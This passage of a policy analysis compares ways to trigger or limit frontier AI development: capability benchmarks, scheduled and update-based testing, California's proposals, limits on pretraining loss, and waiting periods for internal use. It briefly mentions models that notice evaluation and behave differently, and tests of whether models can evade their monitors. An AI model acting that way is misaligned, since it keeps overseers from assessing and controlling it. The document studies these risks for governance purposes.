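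Even well-run tests can become too easy to be useful. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* notes that leading companies justify releasing models partly by citing an upper limit on the risk. A test can provide that limit only if the model fails it, so once every new model passes, the test can no longer show that a model is safe, and a trigger based on passing it applies to every release. The essay suggests giving models problems that nobody has solved, such as the open problems in FrontierMath. Those would be hard to exhaust, but success in research mathematics is weak evidence of whether a model could help somebody make a weapon.

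A model may also recognise that evaluators are testing it and behave differently. Pachocki expects this awareness to increase as base models improve. A capability trigger is therefore more useful for prompting closer scrutiny than for ruling out the need for it.

A law that requires tests also has to say when to run them. The simplest option is to set fixed dates. A developer can plan for them, can't avoid them by splitting or relabelling its training, and has to test even improvements that cost almost nothing. But models can improve a lot between dates. At the average pace of OpenAI's models since o3, they would gain nearly 9 points on Anthropic's index in six months, more than half of the jump from GPT-4o to o1.

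Testing each major update deals with the gap between scheduled tests, but regulators must again define "major", and a company might release ten small changes that add up to a large one. Using both rules limits the weaknesses of each. An obviously large update triggers a test, and the next scheduled test catches the combined effect of smaller changes. Neither rule requires anyone to know what the post-training cost, and the EU's Code of Practice already combines the two for developers that sign it.

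California's November 2026 recommendations would go further. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared them with four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield and Alondra Nelson. According to the Governor of California, the state rather than the companies would set the baseline standards for all AI companies, and it could order a model shut down immediately in an emergency.

The recommended independent testing at every stage would cover post-training regardless of its cost, and would rely more on the testers. Newsom ordered agencies to speed up work on two recently signed laws. One sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Singer and colleagues similarly say that California needs to strengthen its evaluation system. They say legislators may lock in ineffective rules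 if they act too early and leave the public exposed if they wait. In their view, SB 53 was meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence first.

The recommendations may be too broad. If "all AI companies" includes every start-up that fine-tunes an open model, continuous independent testing would cost far more than most of the training it examined. The state could set lighter requirements for small companies and require the full programme only from large ones, but this would bring back a threshold, though one based on company size.

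### Limits on pretraining loss

Pachocki proposes that developers stop at agreed points instead of merely reporting that they have passed them. Developers would promise not to cross "common limits", based on pretraining loss and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible condition for crossing a limit is a successor to the current method of monitoring models by reading their chains of thought.

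The first limit could come up soon. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, according to a passage of his post quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). OpenAI's unreleased model from November had a loss of 0.732. If loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year, as METR's fit suggests for most of 2026, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. Pachocki doesn't claim to know which capabilities will appear there and thinks current tests may not cover them. He sees that uncertainty as one reason to base limits on loss, since a loss limit doesn't require anyone to name the danger in advance.

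Loss also avoids one weakness of compute thresholds. If a developer finds a way to train an equally good base model with a tenth of the FLOP, the compute falls but the loss stays the same. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who prefers loss to compute for this reason. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also supports common limits, and METR's Ajeya Cotra calls loss a natural basis for them.

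Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. If a tokenizer produced 30% more tokens from the same passage, a model that predicted the passage as well as GPT-6.2 Astra would have a loss of about 0.59 instead of 0.76. That model would have crossed a limit of 0.70, while OpenAI's equally good model was allowed to continue. Normalising the losses, as Ivanov did for open-weight models, would fix this, as long as all developers used the same test text.

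Kaplan's objection is harder to answer. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. As Lorica summarises the argument, companies would have a reason to get more out of RL, which has its own alignment problems. They could also use the waiting time to improve their training methods. Faisal adds that they could build smaller base models and do heavier, possibly less safe post-training. A loss limit of 0.89, for example, would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

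A loss limit would therefore make post-training more important to watch. Kaplan would replace the single limit with several measures:

- a capability score taken after post-training, such as Epoch AI's index;
- direct tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it;
- an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the figures, including those for unreleased models. A few days earlier, Mowshowitz had complained that Anthropic preferred capability evaluations but named no concrete alternative to loss. The capability score is one such alternative, though it has the same problems as benchmarks.

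The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, took a position between those of the two companies. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider a simple version of the limit worth adopting but less good than other ways of slowing AI down. They think a competent third party could fairly easily build a shared test text. They worry more about deliberate manipulation, because a company could train a model in ways that worsen its measured loss without making it less capable. To detect this, auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to see whether its loss falls sharply. They may also find it hard to tell whether a new training objective or an odd tokenizer is manipulation or a sincere technical choice.

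Larsen and colleagues worry more about what they call overhang. A company barred from training a better base model can still discover how to train one and save those discoveries until the limit ends. It could then catch up quickly, or a rival could steal the discoveries in the meantime. Other ways of slowing down create overhangs too. If a company moves compute from capability research to safety, it can move it back, and if it delays using a finished model, the model's abilities are already there when the delay ends. Larsen and colleagues answer that the delay is still worthwhile unless the later burst of progress does more harm than the delay did good. They would also like to limit progress in pretraining methods, which would require far more supervision than checking a single number.

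Larsen and colleagues go further than Kaplan on post-training. They find it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then help build even stronger systems despite the limit. They still think an incomplete standard is better than none, because companies that have accepted one limit may later accept others on post-training. Their reasoning rests on a guess about politics. Pachocki also doesn't say in his proposal who would decide whether a company had kept to the limit.

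### Rules for inference

None of these limits on training covers a developer running a finished model at great length. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that new AI laws largely assume that more advanced capabilities come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to inference-time reasoning. Caputo also cited growing evidence that pretraining might be reaching its limits. OpenAI's loss curve for 2026 has weakened that part of the argument, but not the point about inference, since a model can now improve through both pretraining and inference at once.

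Counting inference compute towards a training threshold is impractical when users choose how much to buy. A narrower rule could cover only a developer's own use of its models, which the developer can measure and control. Developers also have access to models before the public does and can afford to run many copies of them.

Faisal reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a rule requiring companies to wait a set number of days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it internally for AI research. The wait would give companies time to test the model before it helps design its successor. The rule would apply whether the model's abilities came from pretraining, a long RL run or a cheap improvement in method, so nobody would have to measure post-training spending.

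The proposal still depends on deciding which models advance the frontier and on a clear date when training ends. RL makes that date hard to fix because a company can use one saved version of a model while it continues to train the next. A rule would probably have to start a new waiting period whenever the company switched its researchers to a substantially better version, and defining "substantially better" would require a capability test. California's proposed power to cap AI systems that design their own successors would face the same difficulty, and most of this work happens inside the company, where outsiders would not notice it.
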